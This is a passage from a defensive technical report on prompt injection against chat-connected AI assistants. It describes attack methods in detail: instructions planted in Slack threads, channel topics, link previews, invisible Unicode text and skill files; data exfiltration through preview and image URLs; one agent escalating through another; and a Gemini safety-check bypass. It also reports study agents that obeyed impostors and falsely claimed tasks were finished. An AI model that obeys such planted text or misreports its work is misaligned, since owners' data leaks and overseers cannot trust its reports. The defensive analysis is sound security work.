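The clearest one involves thread history. OpenClaw checked the person who sent the triggering message but did not apply the allowlist to the earlier messages it fetched from the Slack thread. An attacker who wasn't on the list could post in a thread, and when someone on the list replied there, OpenClaw passed the attacker's text to the model with the other messages. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 2026.4.2 as the first fixed version. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the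 CVE number, classes the flaw as a failure to validate where data came from (*OpenClaw < 2026.4.2*).

Claude Tag now passes an excluded member's thread replies to the model by design, which is similar to behaviour that OpenClaw fixed as a flaw. Claude Tag does at least label the replies as coming from someone the owner meant to exclude. Such text can also enter through places other than thread history, such as channel descriptions, which were involved in another OpenClaw flaw.

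Both VulnCheck and OSV give the thread flaw a low severity score of 2.3 out of 10. The score is based on a limited loss of confidentiality and integrity in OpenClaw itself and no effect on any other system. That may be fair for an assistant that only answers questions. But if the assistant can deploy software or change records, most of the possible harm is to other systems, and an owner who prioritizes repairs by score alone would fix this flaw last.

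When someone presses a button in a chat message, the chat service sends the program a callback, which is a separate kind of event from a new message. According to advisory GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr, OpenClaw processed these callbacks before checking whether the person was authorised, so it could handle a button press from someone whose typed messages it would have ignored. The program must check the person who pressed the button, not the person or bot that posted it, before doing anything else. Cursor's approval prompt failed in much the same way, because the command ran before the developer could answer.

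Edits and membership changes also arrive as events, separate from new messages. Advisory GHSA-v8cg-4474-49v8 concerns such events that skipped the sender check. This can easily happen when a developer writes the check inside the code for new messages and later adds code for other events. An edit can change the text after the original message has passed the check, and a join notice can contain a name that the new member chose. Running every event through a single check is safer than copying the check into the code for each event type, because a new type then can't skip it by accident.

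The fourth advisory, GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86, concerns allowlists that matched display names. On most chat services people can change their display names, so an attacker could take a listed person's name and pass the check. The check would also shut out a listed person who changed their name. The remedy is to compare the account identifier, which stays the same when the name changes. Owners then have to maintain a list of identifiers, which are harder to read than names, but an administrator's screen can show the current name beside each one.

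Even with all four flaws repaired, an OpenClaw allowlist does not protect the people on it from one another. OpenClaw's developers say that one gateway is not meant to separate users who distrust each other. Everyone on the list shares one assistant and can use all of its tools and credentials. A company that wants to serve both its employees and a supplier's staff would need a separate gateway for each group, with separate credentials.

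### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what happens when OpenClaw agents deal with several people at once. Each agent ran on its own cloud machine and had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Other people ("non-owners") could also write to it on Discord or by email. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks and were encouraged to break them, for instance by impersonating someone.

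The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. The set-up placed no restrictions on tool use, so it seems to have left the model to work out which requests only an owner should be able to make. Four of the named agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

That did not work reliably. In one of the study's eleven main cases, agents complied with non-owners, and Shapira and colleagues report that this led to unintended access. In another, someone posed as an agent's owner. In their definitions, Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority, the same confusion that lay behind OpenClaw's display-name flaw. The error is more serious when an agent can edit its own instructions, because an impostor it believes once could change how it behaves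 afterwards.

Some agents also reported that they had finished a task when the machine's state showed otherwise. In one case, an agent disabled its email program to protect a secret without properly checking that it had deleted the secret. An owner who wants to know what an assistant did for a non-owner should therefore check the logs of the machine and the connected services before asking the assistant.

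Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Shapira and colleagues wanted to discover unknown weaknesses, for which one clear example is enough, and they chose representative cases for the report. They also describe five other cases, including one agent that refused to help with email spoofing and another that rejected an attempt at manipulation. But they report only some of the unsuccessful attacks, so the count of eleven agent failures to five other cases does not show that attacks usually succeed. The participants were also trying to cause trouble, parts of the software were faulty, and the team upgraded OpenClaw during the study. The two models ran on separate Discord servers, so the study is a poor basis for comparing them.

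The study is good evidence that these failures can occur in a working system with real conversations, and the team has published the full Discord logs. This evidence is reason enough for an owner not to rely on the model to recognise who is in charge. How often an agent in an ordinary workplace would obey the wrong person remains unknown.

### The checks in order

Ordinary software can make the necessary checks before and after the model runs. It needs to identify the sender before checking permissions, because a permission check is useless if the program has identified the wrong person.

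1. Read the sender's stable account identifier from the event that the chat service supplied. Ignore the display name and anything the message claims about its author. For a bot's post, the identifier shows which bot posted the text but not who wrote it.
2. Check the event type. The program needs a rule for every type it accepts, including edits, button presses and membership changes, and should discard the rest. The rule also has to identify whose account counts, such as the person who pressed the button.
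3. Check the author of every other message before adding it to the model's context, including the message that started the thread. Leave out text from authors who are not on the allowlist. If the assistant can't do its job without that text, record that the context contains it, so that later checks can take this into account.
4. When the model requests a tool call, check whether the requester may perform that particular action on that particular file, record or system, and whether the owner allows it in this channel. Permission to talk to the assistant is not permission to use every tool it has.

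In the invented deployment, suppose an employee replies beneath an error report and asks the assistant to open a code change that fixes the fault. The program recognises the employee's account, accepts the event as a new message, and finds that the report contains text from an unknown person outside the company. The assistant needs the report to know what to fix, so the program includes it and records where it came from. The employee may open code changes, and another person will review this one, so the owner might reasonably let the request proceed. If the employee then asks the assistant to deploy the change, the program refuses because the employee doesn't have permission to deploy, even though the assistant's account does.

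## Link previews, attachments and bot posts as carriers of instructions

A sender check can confirm that a colleague posted a message, but not that the colleague wrote all of it. When someone shares a link, Slack adds text from the linked page. When a bot posts an error report, the report may quote something a stranger typed into a web form. The assistant's program has to separate these parts before it builds the model's prompt, because they are all plain text once they are in it.

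### What a Slack message contains

The record a program receives for a Slack message can hold much more than the typed text and the sender's identifier. Slack's *message event* page and related documentation describe fields whose text may come from different people.

| Field | What it holds | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | The typed message | The person or bot that posted it |
| `attachments` | Extra content below the message, including link previews | The linked page's owner, or an app |
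| `files` | Uploaded files | Whoever wrote each file |
| `blocks` | Formatted text, images and buttons | The sender or an app, which may be quoting someone else |
| `bot_id`, `bot_profile` | The bot that posted the message | Whoever set up the bot |
| `username`, `icons` | A name and picture that replace the bot's usual ones | Whoever programmed the post |

The word "attachment" can be misleading because, in Slack's records, it means the extra content below a message, while an upload is called a "file".

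In a sample record for Slack's *conversations.history method*, someone posts a joke with a link. The record also contains an attachment with a site name, a description and a thumbnail from the linked site. The attachment is probably a link preview, judging by the thumbnail's address, although Slack doesn't call it one and presents the sample as an example of formatted messages from bots. The only account identifier in the record belongs to the person who posted the joke.

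The quickest way to turn such a record into a prompt is to join all its text and put the sender's identifier in front. With Slack's sample, the prompt would then attribute both the joke and the sentence "This is likely a pun about the weather." to the same person. The record stores the two separately, but once the program has joined them, no later check can determine where the sender's words end.

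Reading only the `text` field avoids this problem, but the assistant may then read something different from what people see. According to the documentation for Slack's Python library, when a post has blocks, its `text` is only a fallback for apps that can't display them. A bot could therefore put a harmless notice in the blocks and something else in `text`. Attachments also have a fallback, and in the sample it differs from the description.

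People may not see all of a message even when they and the assistant receive the same text. According to Slack's *Legacy secondary message attachments*, Slack collapses an attachment's text if it has at least 700 characters or five line breaks. Readers must then click to see the rest, while a program that reads the message record gets the full text.

An owner who connects a ready-made tool may not know which message fields it passes to the assistant. One Slack MCP server, listed by Glama, has an optional setting that adds attachments, blocks and files to the messages it returns. Turning it on lets text written by people outside the channel reach the assistant.

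A careful implementation stores each part of a message separately and records who posted it and who wrote it. The author entry may be as vague as "the owner of this website" or "unknown person outside the company", but that is enough for a later check to treat the text as an outsider's.

### Link previews

A link preview, or unfurl, is the title, text and image that a chat service fetches and shows when a message contains a link. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* explains that Slack's servers fetch each linked address to find out what kind of content it holds. For an ordinary web page, they look for OpenGraph or X Card metadata, tags that a site's owner adds to the page's code to describe it to other services. An undated guide, Whole Lotta Nothing's *Everything you ever wanted to know about unfurling*, adds that Slack first tries oEmbed, through which a site can supply its own preview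 content, and uses the page's general description if it finds nothing better.

The page's owner controls all of these sources, and none of their text has to appear on the page. An employee can read the whole page, find nothing wrong, and still bring text they never saw into the channel by posting the link. The owner needs someone in the workspace to share the link, but doesn't need a Slack account. Slack's requests also include identifying names such as Slack-LinkExpanding, which Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* lists. A web server could recognise those names and send Slack a different description from the one it sends everyone else.

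There appears to be no published case of an injection reaching an assistant through a preview fetched by Slack or another named chat service, so this path is inferred from the message format. The nearest evidence is research, summarised by Promptfoo, on agents that fetch previews themselves. Attackers can put instructions in a page's title, description or OpenGraph tags, and the agent passes them to the model when it previews the link. In Slack, the chat service fetches the preview instead of the agent, but the model would receive the same kind of text. An owner can test a particular assistant by posting a link to a page they control, with a harmless made-up word in its description, and asking the assistant what the preview says.

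The timing of that test matters because an app supplies a link preview after Slack notifies it that someone posted a link to a web domain it covers. Each app can cover up to five domains. An assistant that answers a mention immediately may see the message without its preview, while one that fetches the channel's history an hour later gets both. The same delay could let a preview get past a filter that inspects messages only as they arrive.

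Previews supplied by apps also show material that not everyone could see on the page itself. When someone posts a link to a private ticket, Slack lets the app require that person to log in, but then shows the preview to the whole channel. The ticket's title may be in a customer's own words, and the assistant can read it without access to the ticket system.

Slack's documentation is unclear about when automated posts get previews. It says that Slack by default previews all links in messages from people and apps, including posts made through incoming webhooks (addresses where outside software can send messages). But its webhook examples say that a link to an ordinary text page gets no preview unless the developer asks for one. An owner who wants no previews in a bot's posts should have the bot turn off both of Slack's preview settings, one for text pages and one for media. This also helps prevent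 data leaks through previews of links that an assistant posts.

### Files and text that people cannot see

An uploaded file appears under the uploader's name, even if someone else wrote it. Slack AI, Slack's earlier assistant, began to use files in its answers on 14 August 2024. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* warned that an attacker might then no longer need to be in Slack. An employee could download a PDF containing instructions in white text and upload it to the workspace, where Slack AI would read it. PromptArmor finished its tests before the change and did not try this attack. It based its warning on how Slack AI had handled injected messages.

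White text can hide instructions from a person viewing a file, but a program usually extracts the characters and ignores their colour. Very small type has the same effect. Willison describes a 2025 case in which Google's coding agent Antigravity read instructions hidden on a web page in type one pixel high.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but that most programs don't display. Someone can write a whole sentence in them and paste it into a file or message that looks normal. Embrace The Red demonstrated this with a source code file whose invisible instructions took control of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to its advisory, Anthropic's models interpreted such characters as instructions, and Anthropic did not consider this a vulnerability.

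Images may also carry instructions, though there is less evidence for this. A model that accepts images can often read the words in a screenshot, which a text-only filter will miss. Images can also come with alternative text, a description for people who can't see the picture. Slack's sample previews include alternative text, and most people in the channel would never notice it.

A program can remove tag characters before the model sees them. This loses little, since their main everyday use is in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. For white text, the program could turn each page into a picture and use text recognition to extract only what is visible. That would be slower, misread some figures and lose a spreadsheet's formulas. Text in a nearly white shade might also get through.

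Neither measure stops an instruction in ordinary black type on page 40 of a manual. The employee who uploaded the manual may not have read that far, and most people would not recognise an instruction to an assistant if it resembled the rest of the page. Cleaning a file limits the model's copy to what a person could see, but an outsider still wrote that text.

### Bot posts

Even when a bot post quotes an outsider, it looks like internal information because someone in the company installed the bot. In the invented deployment, suppose a stranger types an instruction into the delivery address field on the company's website. The ordering software can't process the address, so it creates an error report containing the instruction. A bot then posts the report in the Slack channel under the name of the company's monitoring service.

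Every program has worked as intended. The error report needs to include the address because the address caused the fault, and the bot has posted the report as it should. But when an employee asks the assistant to investigate, the stranger's text reaches a model that can open code changes.

Slack's *bot_message message* describes a post by an older type of app as a message like a normal user's, except that no user is associated with it. The `bot_id` field shows which bot sent the post, and a program can use it to look up the bot's registered name and icon. A post may also have its own name and icon, which replace the registered ones on screen. The displayed name in Slack's sample is "github", which doesn't prove that the post came from GitHub's app, so here too the program should identify the sender by `bot_id`.

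A program can identify bot posts from older apps by their special event type, and those from current apps by their `bot_id` and `bot_profile` fields. A program that checks only for the older event type could mistake a current app's post for a person's and trust it too much.

Bot posts are easier to fix at the source than previews or files, because the company usually controls the bot's template. The invented company could have its bot put the customer's input in a separate part of the post from the error type, time and code location. The assistant's program could then treat the two parts differently. If the template mixes everything into one paragraph, the program has to infer which words came from outside, and an attacker can write text that makes it get this wrong.

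### Channel topics in OpenClaw's system prompt

The developer's standing instructions form the system prompt, which AI companies train their models to trust more than anything else they read. In OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.2, Slack channel topics and descriptions could also end up in the system prompt. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) describes this as untrusted channel information that the system treated as higher-trust input. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

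A channel's topic, the short line at the top, is easy to overlook. A developer might include it in the prompt so that the model knows what the channel is for, but someone in the workspace can edit it. If the program includes the topic in every prompt, it also lasts longer than a message, because it stays until someone changes it.

The advisory's title says that the flaw allows "Remote Code Execution", meaning that an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer. Flaws of that kind often receive scores near the top of the scale, but this one received 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. vuln.today's *Openclaw CVE-2026-24764* (2026) lists the values behind the score:

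- The attacker can work over a network but needs some existing access.
- The attack is difficult and requires another person to do something.
- The harm to confidentiality and integrity is low, and the flaw does not make the system unavailable.

OSV's entry does not explain the mismatch. Most likely, the title describes the worst final outcome, while the score covers only what the flaw itself adds. An attacker could run a command only if they changed the topic of a channel where OpenClaw works, someone used the assistant there, the model followed the injected text, and the assistant had a tool that can run commands. The original advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026), is more cautious than its title. It says that a successful injection could cause unintended tool calls or expose data where the owner has enabled tools.

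The score is low largely because the assumed harm is low. If all three kinds of harm were rated high and nothing else changed, the standard CVSS formula would give 7.1, which counts as high. Like the score for OpenClaw's thread-history flaw, this one fits only an assistant that can do little beyond answering questions.

Nobody seems to have used the flaw in a real attack. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), includes an assessment from 19 February 2026 that lists exploitation as "none" and the attack as not automatable. vuln.today reports that public exploit code appeared the same day, but that doesn't show that anyone was attacked with it.

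The safest approach for developers is to keep the system prompt free of anything that people can edit through the chat service, including the channel's name, its topic and members' display names. If the assistant needs to know what a channel is for, the assistant's owner can write a description in its settings, where only the owner can change it.

### Phone notifications read by Gemini

An assistant can also receive chat messages without being connected to the chat service. Google's Gemini can read out the notifications on an Android phone, and these contain text from anyone who can message the phone's owner. In *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach describes how he used this feature to inject instructions. SafeBreach lists WhatsApp, Slack, SMS, Signal, Instagram and Messenger among the possible carriers. The attacker only had to make a notification appear,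 and the owner then had to ask Gemini to read the notifications. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the attack did not require a malicious app on the phone.

Yair could at first control only what Gemini told the user, but that was already serious. Gemini would announce a message from the user's manager that the manager had never sent, so the user, like the model, was misled about who wrote what. The attacker didn't need to know a name, because the injected text could make Gemini take one from another notification on the phone. People often use this feature while driving or with their hands full, when they are unlikely to check the screen.

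Triggering actions was harder. Google had strengthened Gemini after SafeBreach's earlier attack through calendar invitations, and Gemini now blocked every attempt at the old method, which planted an instruction to take effect after the user's next reply. Yair got around this with a question that seemed harmless to the user, but whose answer Gemini's safety check counted as consent to something else.

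With that method, Yair had Gemini open a connected window in a home and save a false name for the user in its long-term memory. He also created a daily task for Gemini to read the user's recent messages. Because Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account, a false entry planted through a phone could affect conversations on other devices. In another demonstration, Gemini opened Zoom and joined a meeting that streamed the user's video. Yair had configured the phone for this test to send requests for SafeBreach's web address to a local server, so the demonstration did not include setting up a real website for the attack.

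SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a filter that looks for suspicious text, had stopped the attacks. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, Google made the fix on its servers, and researchers found no evidence of attacks on real users. SafeBreach gives no success rate for the attacks that worked, so its account doesn't show how reliable they were before the fix.

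The work matters for Slack channels because a notification may contain different words from the message itself. According to Slack's documentation, mobile notifications can use an attachment's fallback text, which people reading the channel normally don't see. A bot post could therefore look harmless in the channel while its notification gives a phone assistant different text to read. SafeBreach did not test this. An owner who controls only the Slack assistant would have no record of what the phone assistant read.

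### An injection passed from one agent to another

Companies increasingly connect several agents, and an instruction that reaches one agent may be passed to another with more permissions. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, demonstrated this in ServiceNow, a platform that many businesses use for support tickets. AppOmni sells security software for such platforms, including a product that monitors agents. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find one another and share work, and Costello used two ready-made ones. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

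Costello created an account that could open tickets but could not read other people's, and used it to open a ticket with an instruction in its description. An administrator then asked the first agent to deal with the ticket. That agent could not carry out the injected instruction itself, so the system recruited the record-management agent, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where Costello could read it.

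The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello had an agent give a malicious user the administrator role, and he used email to send out the contents of records where the system supported it.

No single agent needed every permission the attacker wanted. The ticket agent only read and summarised, so it would have looked fairly safe in a table that listed only its own tools. For each agent, the owner also has to list the tools of every other agent it can call. By default, ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place on one team and made them discoverable to each other, so an administrator might not have known that they were connected.

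ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November and quoted him as saying "it isn't a bug in the AI". Costello recommends putting agents with different tasks in separate teams and requiring human approval for powerful tools, and he warns against a setting that can override the approval requirement. Separate teams would have stopped the attack on the confidential ticket, because the ticket agent could not have recruited the agent that changed records.

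Agents in a Slack channel can pass on text without any such feature, since one agent's post may become part of another's context. If the invented company added an agent that summarised support tickets in the channel, its summaries would look like the work of a trusted program. A customer's instruction might survive in a summary, and the assistant that can open code changes would then read it without seeing the ticket. The summary needs the same origin label as the ticket, because a model's rewrite does not make an outsider's text trustworthy.

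### Deciding what reaches the model

For each of these carriers, a program can leave the content out, fetch it only when the requester asks, extract a few fields, or keep all of it and label its origin. The first three options all lose some information.

| Carrier | If the program leaves it out | If it fetches it only on request | If it extracts a few fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link preview | The assistant sees a bare address and can't say what the link is about | The requester waits, and the whole page may bring in more outside text than the preview did | The title without the description may be too vague |
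| Uploaded file | People must copy the relevant parts into their request | The assistant misses a useful file that nobody mentioned | Comments, explanations and layout disappear |
| Bot post | The assistant misses the fault or ticket that people are discussing | It can't notice a pattern across several reports | The customer's input, which may explain the fault, disappears |
| Channel topic | The assistant may not know what the channel is for | Little, because few requests depend on the topic | Little, if the owner keeps a fixed list of channel purposes |
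| Another agent's message | People must pass results between agents themselves | Agents can't respond to one another's work automatically | Reasons and doubts disappear, leaving only the result |

Extracting fields works best when software can check each value against a narrow rule. For example, it can require an error code to be on a fixed list and a time to contain only a date and numbers. But a ticket's author can write anything in the title, so extracting that field limits the length of an injection without preventing one.

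Keeping everything and labeling it with its origin preserves the most information. Models don't always follow such labels, so ordinary software should check the label before a tool call and refuse actions that the text's author should not be able to influence. This works only if the program attaches the label when it first reads the record and keeps it attached through each later step.

The invented company would probably choose a different option for each carrier. It could leave out previews and the channel topic, since employees can say what a link is about. The assistant could read a file only when an employee names it in a request. It would normally receive only the error code, the time and the location in the software from an error report. That is enough to find most faults in the code, but not one caused by an unusual character in a customer's address. An employee could then ask for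 the full report, and the program would add the customer's text with a label.

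## Links and images that send data out

A link preview brings outside text into a channel, but the request that fetches it can also send private text out. A web address can contain data, and websites commonly log the full address of every request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. An assistant that follows an injected instruction can therefore post a link to the attacker's site with a customer's email address or a password at the end. The chat service then requests the page to build a preview, and the attacker's server logs the private text.

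The attacker needs no account in the workspace, and the page behind the link can be empty. If the chat service previews links, the data has usually been sent before anyone reads the message, and deleting the message doesn't undo the leak. Without previews, the data is sent only when someone clicks the link, so the attacker has to mislead a person as well as a model.

Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* described this route in 2024, using Slack as the example. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog, posted a link through an incoming webhook and found a request from Slack's preview program in his server's log. Slack's servers will fetch whatever address the assistant posts, so an owner who has cut the assistant's own machine off from the web is still exposed.

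Posting a message becomes a privileged action whenever the assistant can read something that the author of the triggering text can't. The table for the invented deployment understates this where it marks posting as allowed for supplier guests. Guests can post, but they can't search public channels. If a guest's message makes the assistant search those channels and post a link containing what it found, the guest receives text they had no right to read. The owner has to assess the risk of the posting tool together with every tool that reads.

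### Anthropic's archived Slack server

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published several reference servers, programs that showed developers how to connect an assistant to a service. One let an assistant read and post in Slack. An owner could limit its posts to a single private channel. Letting the assistant post there without asking each time seemed safe, because the worst outcome appeared to be a strange message that only colleagues would see.

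Link previews removed that limit, as Embrace The Red showed in a 2025 advisory. In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. The document contained an instruction to read the latest message in another channel and add it to a link in the summary. Claude posted the link in a private channel, Slack requested the page to build a preview, and the message text appeared in Rehberger's server log. As the attacker, he had no access to either channel.

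The other demonstration used the source code file with invisible instructions that took control of Claude Code. The agent opened the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and posted a link containing an API key. A link to an image was slightly worse, because three different Slack programs requested it and each request carried the key.

Anthropic's server didn't specify Slack's two preview settings, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, when it posted a message or a reply, so Slack used its default and requested the previews. Rehberger set both to false in the functions that post messages and replies, and the preview requests stopped in his test.

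Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server on 29 May, but he could not establish whether his report was the reason. The archived server would get no official patch, though people could still download it. Anthropic agreed to publication, but Rehberger did not expect the company to issue a CVE entry. VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-34072 instead, and the US National Vulnerability Database published the entry on 2 July.

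The server had more than 14,000 downloads a week at the time of the advisory, from which Rehberger inferred that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. He may be right, but weekly downloads are a poor measure of installations. An automated build can download the same package many times a day, and a company that installed the server months earlier does not appear in the weekly count.

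VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default deployments as affected and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Rehberger gave it 7.5 (high) and published no breakdown, but VulnCheck's breakdown helps explain the gap. VulnCheck assumed that an attack requires no existing access and no action by anyone else. It also rated the harm to the integrity and availability of other systems as high, although the description in NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) covers only data theft. NIST had not added its own score.

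Rehberger's lower score seems to fit his demonstrations better, since a user had to give the agent a malicious file in both cases. As with the OpenClaw flaws, the harm depends on what each assistant can access. An owner who still runs the archived server should add the settings or replace the program. After replacing it, the owner should post a test link through the new program to see whether Slack requests it.

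### Which apps fetch the links that an assistant writes

Chat services other than Slack also make previews. In *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, published in February 2026, PromptArmor invited people to test their own combination of agent and app using a website that recorded preview requests and the data in the requested addresses. Visitors could claim a log entry as theirs and report which agent had written the link, or report an agent whose links had produced no request.

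PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed when people used it through Telegram with the default configuration. Setting `linkPreview` to false for Telegram, a one-line change in OpenClaw's configuration file, stopped the same test from sending any data to the website. The setting applies only to Telegram, so anyone who also uses OpenClaw through Slack or Discord has to check those separately.

The results visitors submitted don't measure how common the problem is. People chose whether to take part, and those who had heard of the risk or used a popular agent were probably more likely to. If one agent had fifty reports and another had two, the difference might only reflect how many people use each. A log entry is good evidence that some service requested a link, but PromptArmor had only the visitor's word for which agent was involved and could not know whether the visitor had kept the default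 settings.

The test also didn't cover whether an attacker could get the agent to write the link, which depends on the model. A preview request shows only that the app will fetch a link once the agent has written it. Previews depend on a setting that an owner can check in a minute.

PromptArmor would like chat services to let people switch previews off for a single chat or channel. One setting would then cover every bot in a channel. At present each bot's developer has to remember the preview settings, and Anthropic did not.

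### Images that leaked file links from Copilot Cowork

A message can also send data out when someone opens it. If it contains an image stored on an outside website, the reader's app requests the image to show it, and the image's address can contain private text, just as a link can. The reader sees a picture, or nothing if the image is one pixel wide.

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack of this kind on Microsoft's assistant for email, Teams and files. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. But PromptArmor found that it sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user whose account it was working under, and that the user had no setting to change this.

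The exception looks harmless, since a message to oneself tells nobody anything new. But Copilot Cowork could also create download links that already included authorisation, so that anyone who had such a link could download the file without logging in. The attack combined the two:

1. The user adds a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, that they found online. The attacker has hidden an injection in it.
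2. The user asks for a review of the week's work, and the assistant loads the skill.
3. Following the injection, the assistant creates download links for recent files. It puts them in the addresses of images on the attacker's website and sends the user a Teams message containing those images.
4. The user opens the message, and Teams requests the images. The attacker reads the download links in the server log and fetches the files.

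Copilot Cowork's record of the task did not show the images. Even a user who expanded the record and clicked on the Teams step would not have seen what the assistant had put in the message.

The attack worked in all five trials that PromptArmor reports. The assistant first chose automatically between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. PromptArmor then selected Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two, and the same injection worked again. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent documents and so leaked more of them.

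The attack succeeded in all five trials, so it was not a fluke, but five trials are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. An attack that works 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row in about one of 20 such tests. Placing the injection in a skill file also favoured the attacker, because the assistant is supposed to follow skills and the injection took up only five of the file's 81 lines. PromptArmor maintains that the attack does not depend on where the injection comes from, but an injection in an ordinary message in a busy channel might well succeed less often.

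PromptArmor reports no response from Microsoft to this finding. It published the attack as a design risk rather than a bug for Microsoft to fix, and says it separately reported a flaw that let data leave the assistant's isolated working environment directly. Administrators can block downloads of files that have a certain sensitivity label or are on a particular site in SharePoint, Microsoft's store for shared documents. This stops the assistant from creating the download links, but people can then open those files only in a browser, and can't print them, synchronise them or use them in the desktop versions of Word and Excel. Few companies would accept these limits for all their documents, though they may be reasonable for payroll.

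A scheduled task would make the attack worse. People are likely to automate a weekly review, and a poisoned skill could then leak each week's files without another request.

### EchoLeak, in which Teams relayed the request

Microsoft had dealt with a related flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in Microsoft 365 Copilot a year earlier. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs, the team behind CurXecute, bypassed several protections that Microsoft had built to stop data from leaking out of Copilot.

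Only a company's employees can use its Copilot, but Copilot searches their mailboxes, and anyone can send them email. The attacker sent an employee a long email with sections on ordinary office subjects and put the same instructions in each section. This made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of the email when the employee asked about one of those subjects. The employee did not have to open the email.

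The message got past Microsoft's injection filter because its instructions seemed to address the employee and didn't mention an AI system. The instructions led Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. Microsoft's software also removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed those written in a less common form of Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting.

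The remaining barrier was Copilot's content security policy, which limits the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. The attacker's domain was not on the list of allowed domains, so the browser would have refused to request the image. But the list did include Microsoft Teams, and Aim Labs found a Teams address that would fetch any other address on a visitor's behalf. The browser allowed the request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the private data still in the address.

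Aim Labs had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, which the Teams address did not require. The injection also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to look for it.

In *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, Reddy and Gujral date its discovery to January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia also claims that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. His team sold protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim is plausible because the faults were in Microsoft's own filters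 and list.

The same kind of flaw appeared again in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which the security company Varonis found in the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The relay was an address at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the policy also allowed. An image in Copilot's answer could trigger a request before the software that cleans the answer had finished. Microsoft gave this flaw its highest severity rating and has also fixed it.

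### Turning previews off

For an assistant in Slack, the easiest remedy is to switch off both preview settings, because nobody then has to judge which websites are safe. Colleagues won't see a title and picture under the assistant's links, but they can still open them.

The developer should set the two values in the program itself. If the model can set them through the posting tool, an injection can get it to turn previews on. The values also need to apply to every message the program posts, including replies and scheduled messages, because a single function that omits them can leak data.

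The settings apply only to the assistant's own messages. If a colleague copies the link into a new message, Slack treats it as that colleague's link and previews it by default. The settings also don't stop an assistant from sending data out through a tool that opens web pages. Superhuman's email assistant had such a tool, and PromptArmor could make it put the contents of an inbox in a web address and open that address, without needing a message or preview.

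### Lists of allowed domains

An allowlist limits software to requesting addresses at domains that the owner or vendor has approved. Vendors like it because previews and images from familiar sites still work. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* offers developers an allowlist for pages that Claude opens, and Rehberger suggested one for previews in the archived Slack server.

A list of approved domains depends on the vendor's knowledge of each domain, which can go out of date. ForcedLeak, a vulnerability that Noma Security researchers found in 2025, shows how this happens. It affected Agentforce, the AI agents in Salesforce's customer management software. Anyone could put an injection in a company's online enquiry form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that enquiry, the agent collected other customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

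Salesforce's policy should have blocked the image, but it still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain themselves and received the data. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying that theft "would have been impossible" without this gap. Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had repaired it by 8 September, according to Information Security Buzz. Salesforce took the domain back. It now stops its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list, according to The Hacker News (2025).

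Superhuman's policy allowed images from the Google Docs domain, which an attacker could use to collect data even though Google still owned it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that Google Forms uses the same domain and that a form's owner can create addresses with the answers already filled in. Requesting such an address submits the form. An injected email made the assistant put the user's other emails in one of these addresses and present it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the emails to the attacker's form.

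One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday.

Other lists have failed in similar ways. The table includes two more cases Willison recorded, one in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and one in Google's Antigravity.

| Product | What the list allowed | How the attacker could receive the data |
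|---|---|---|
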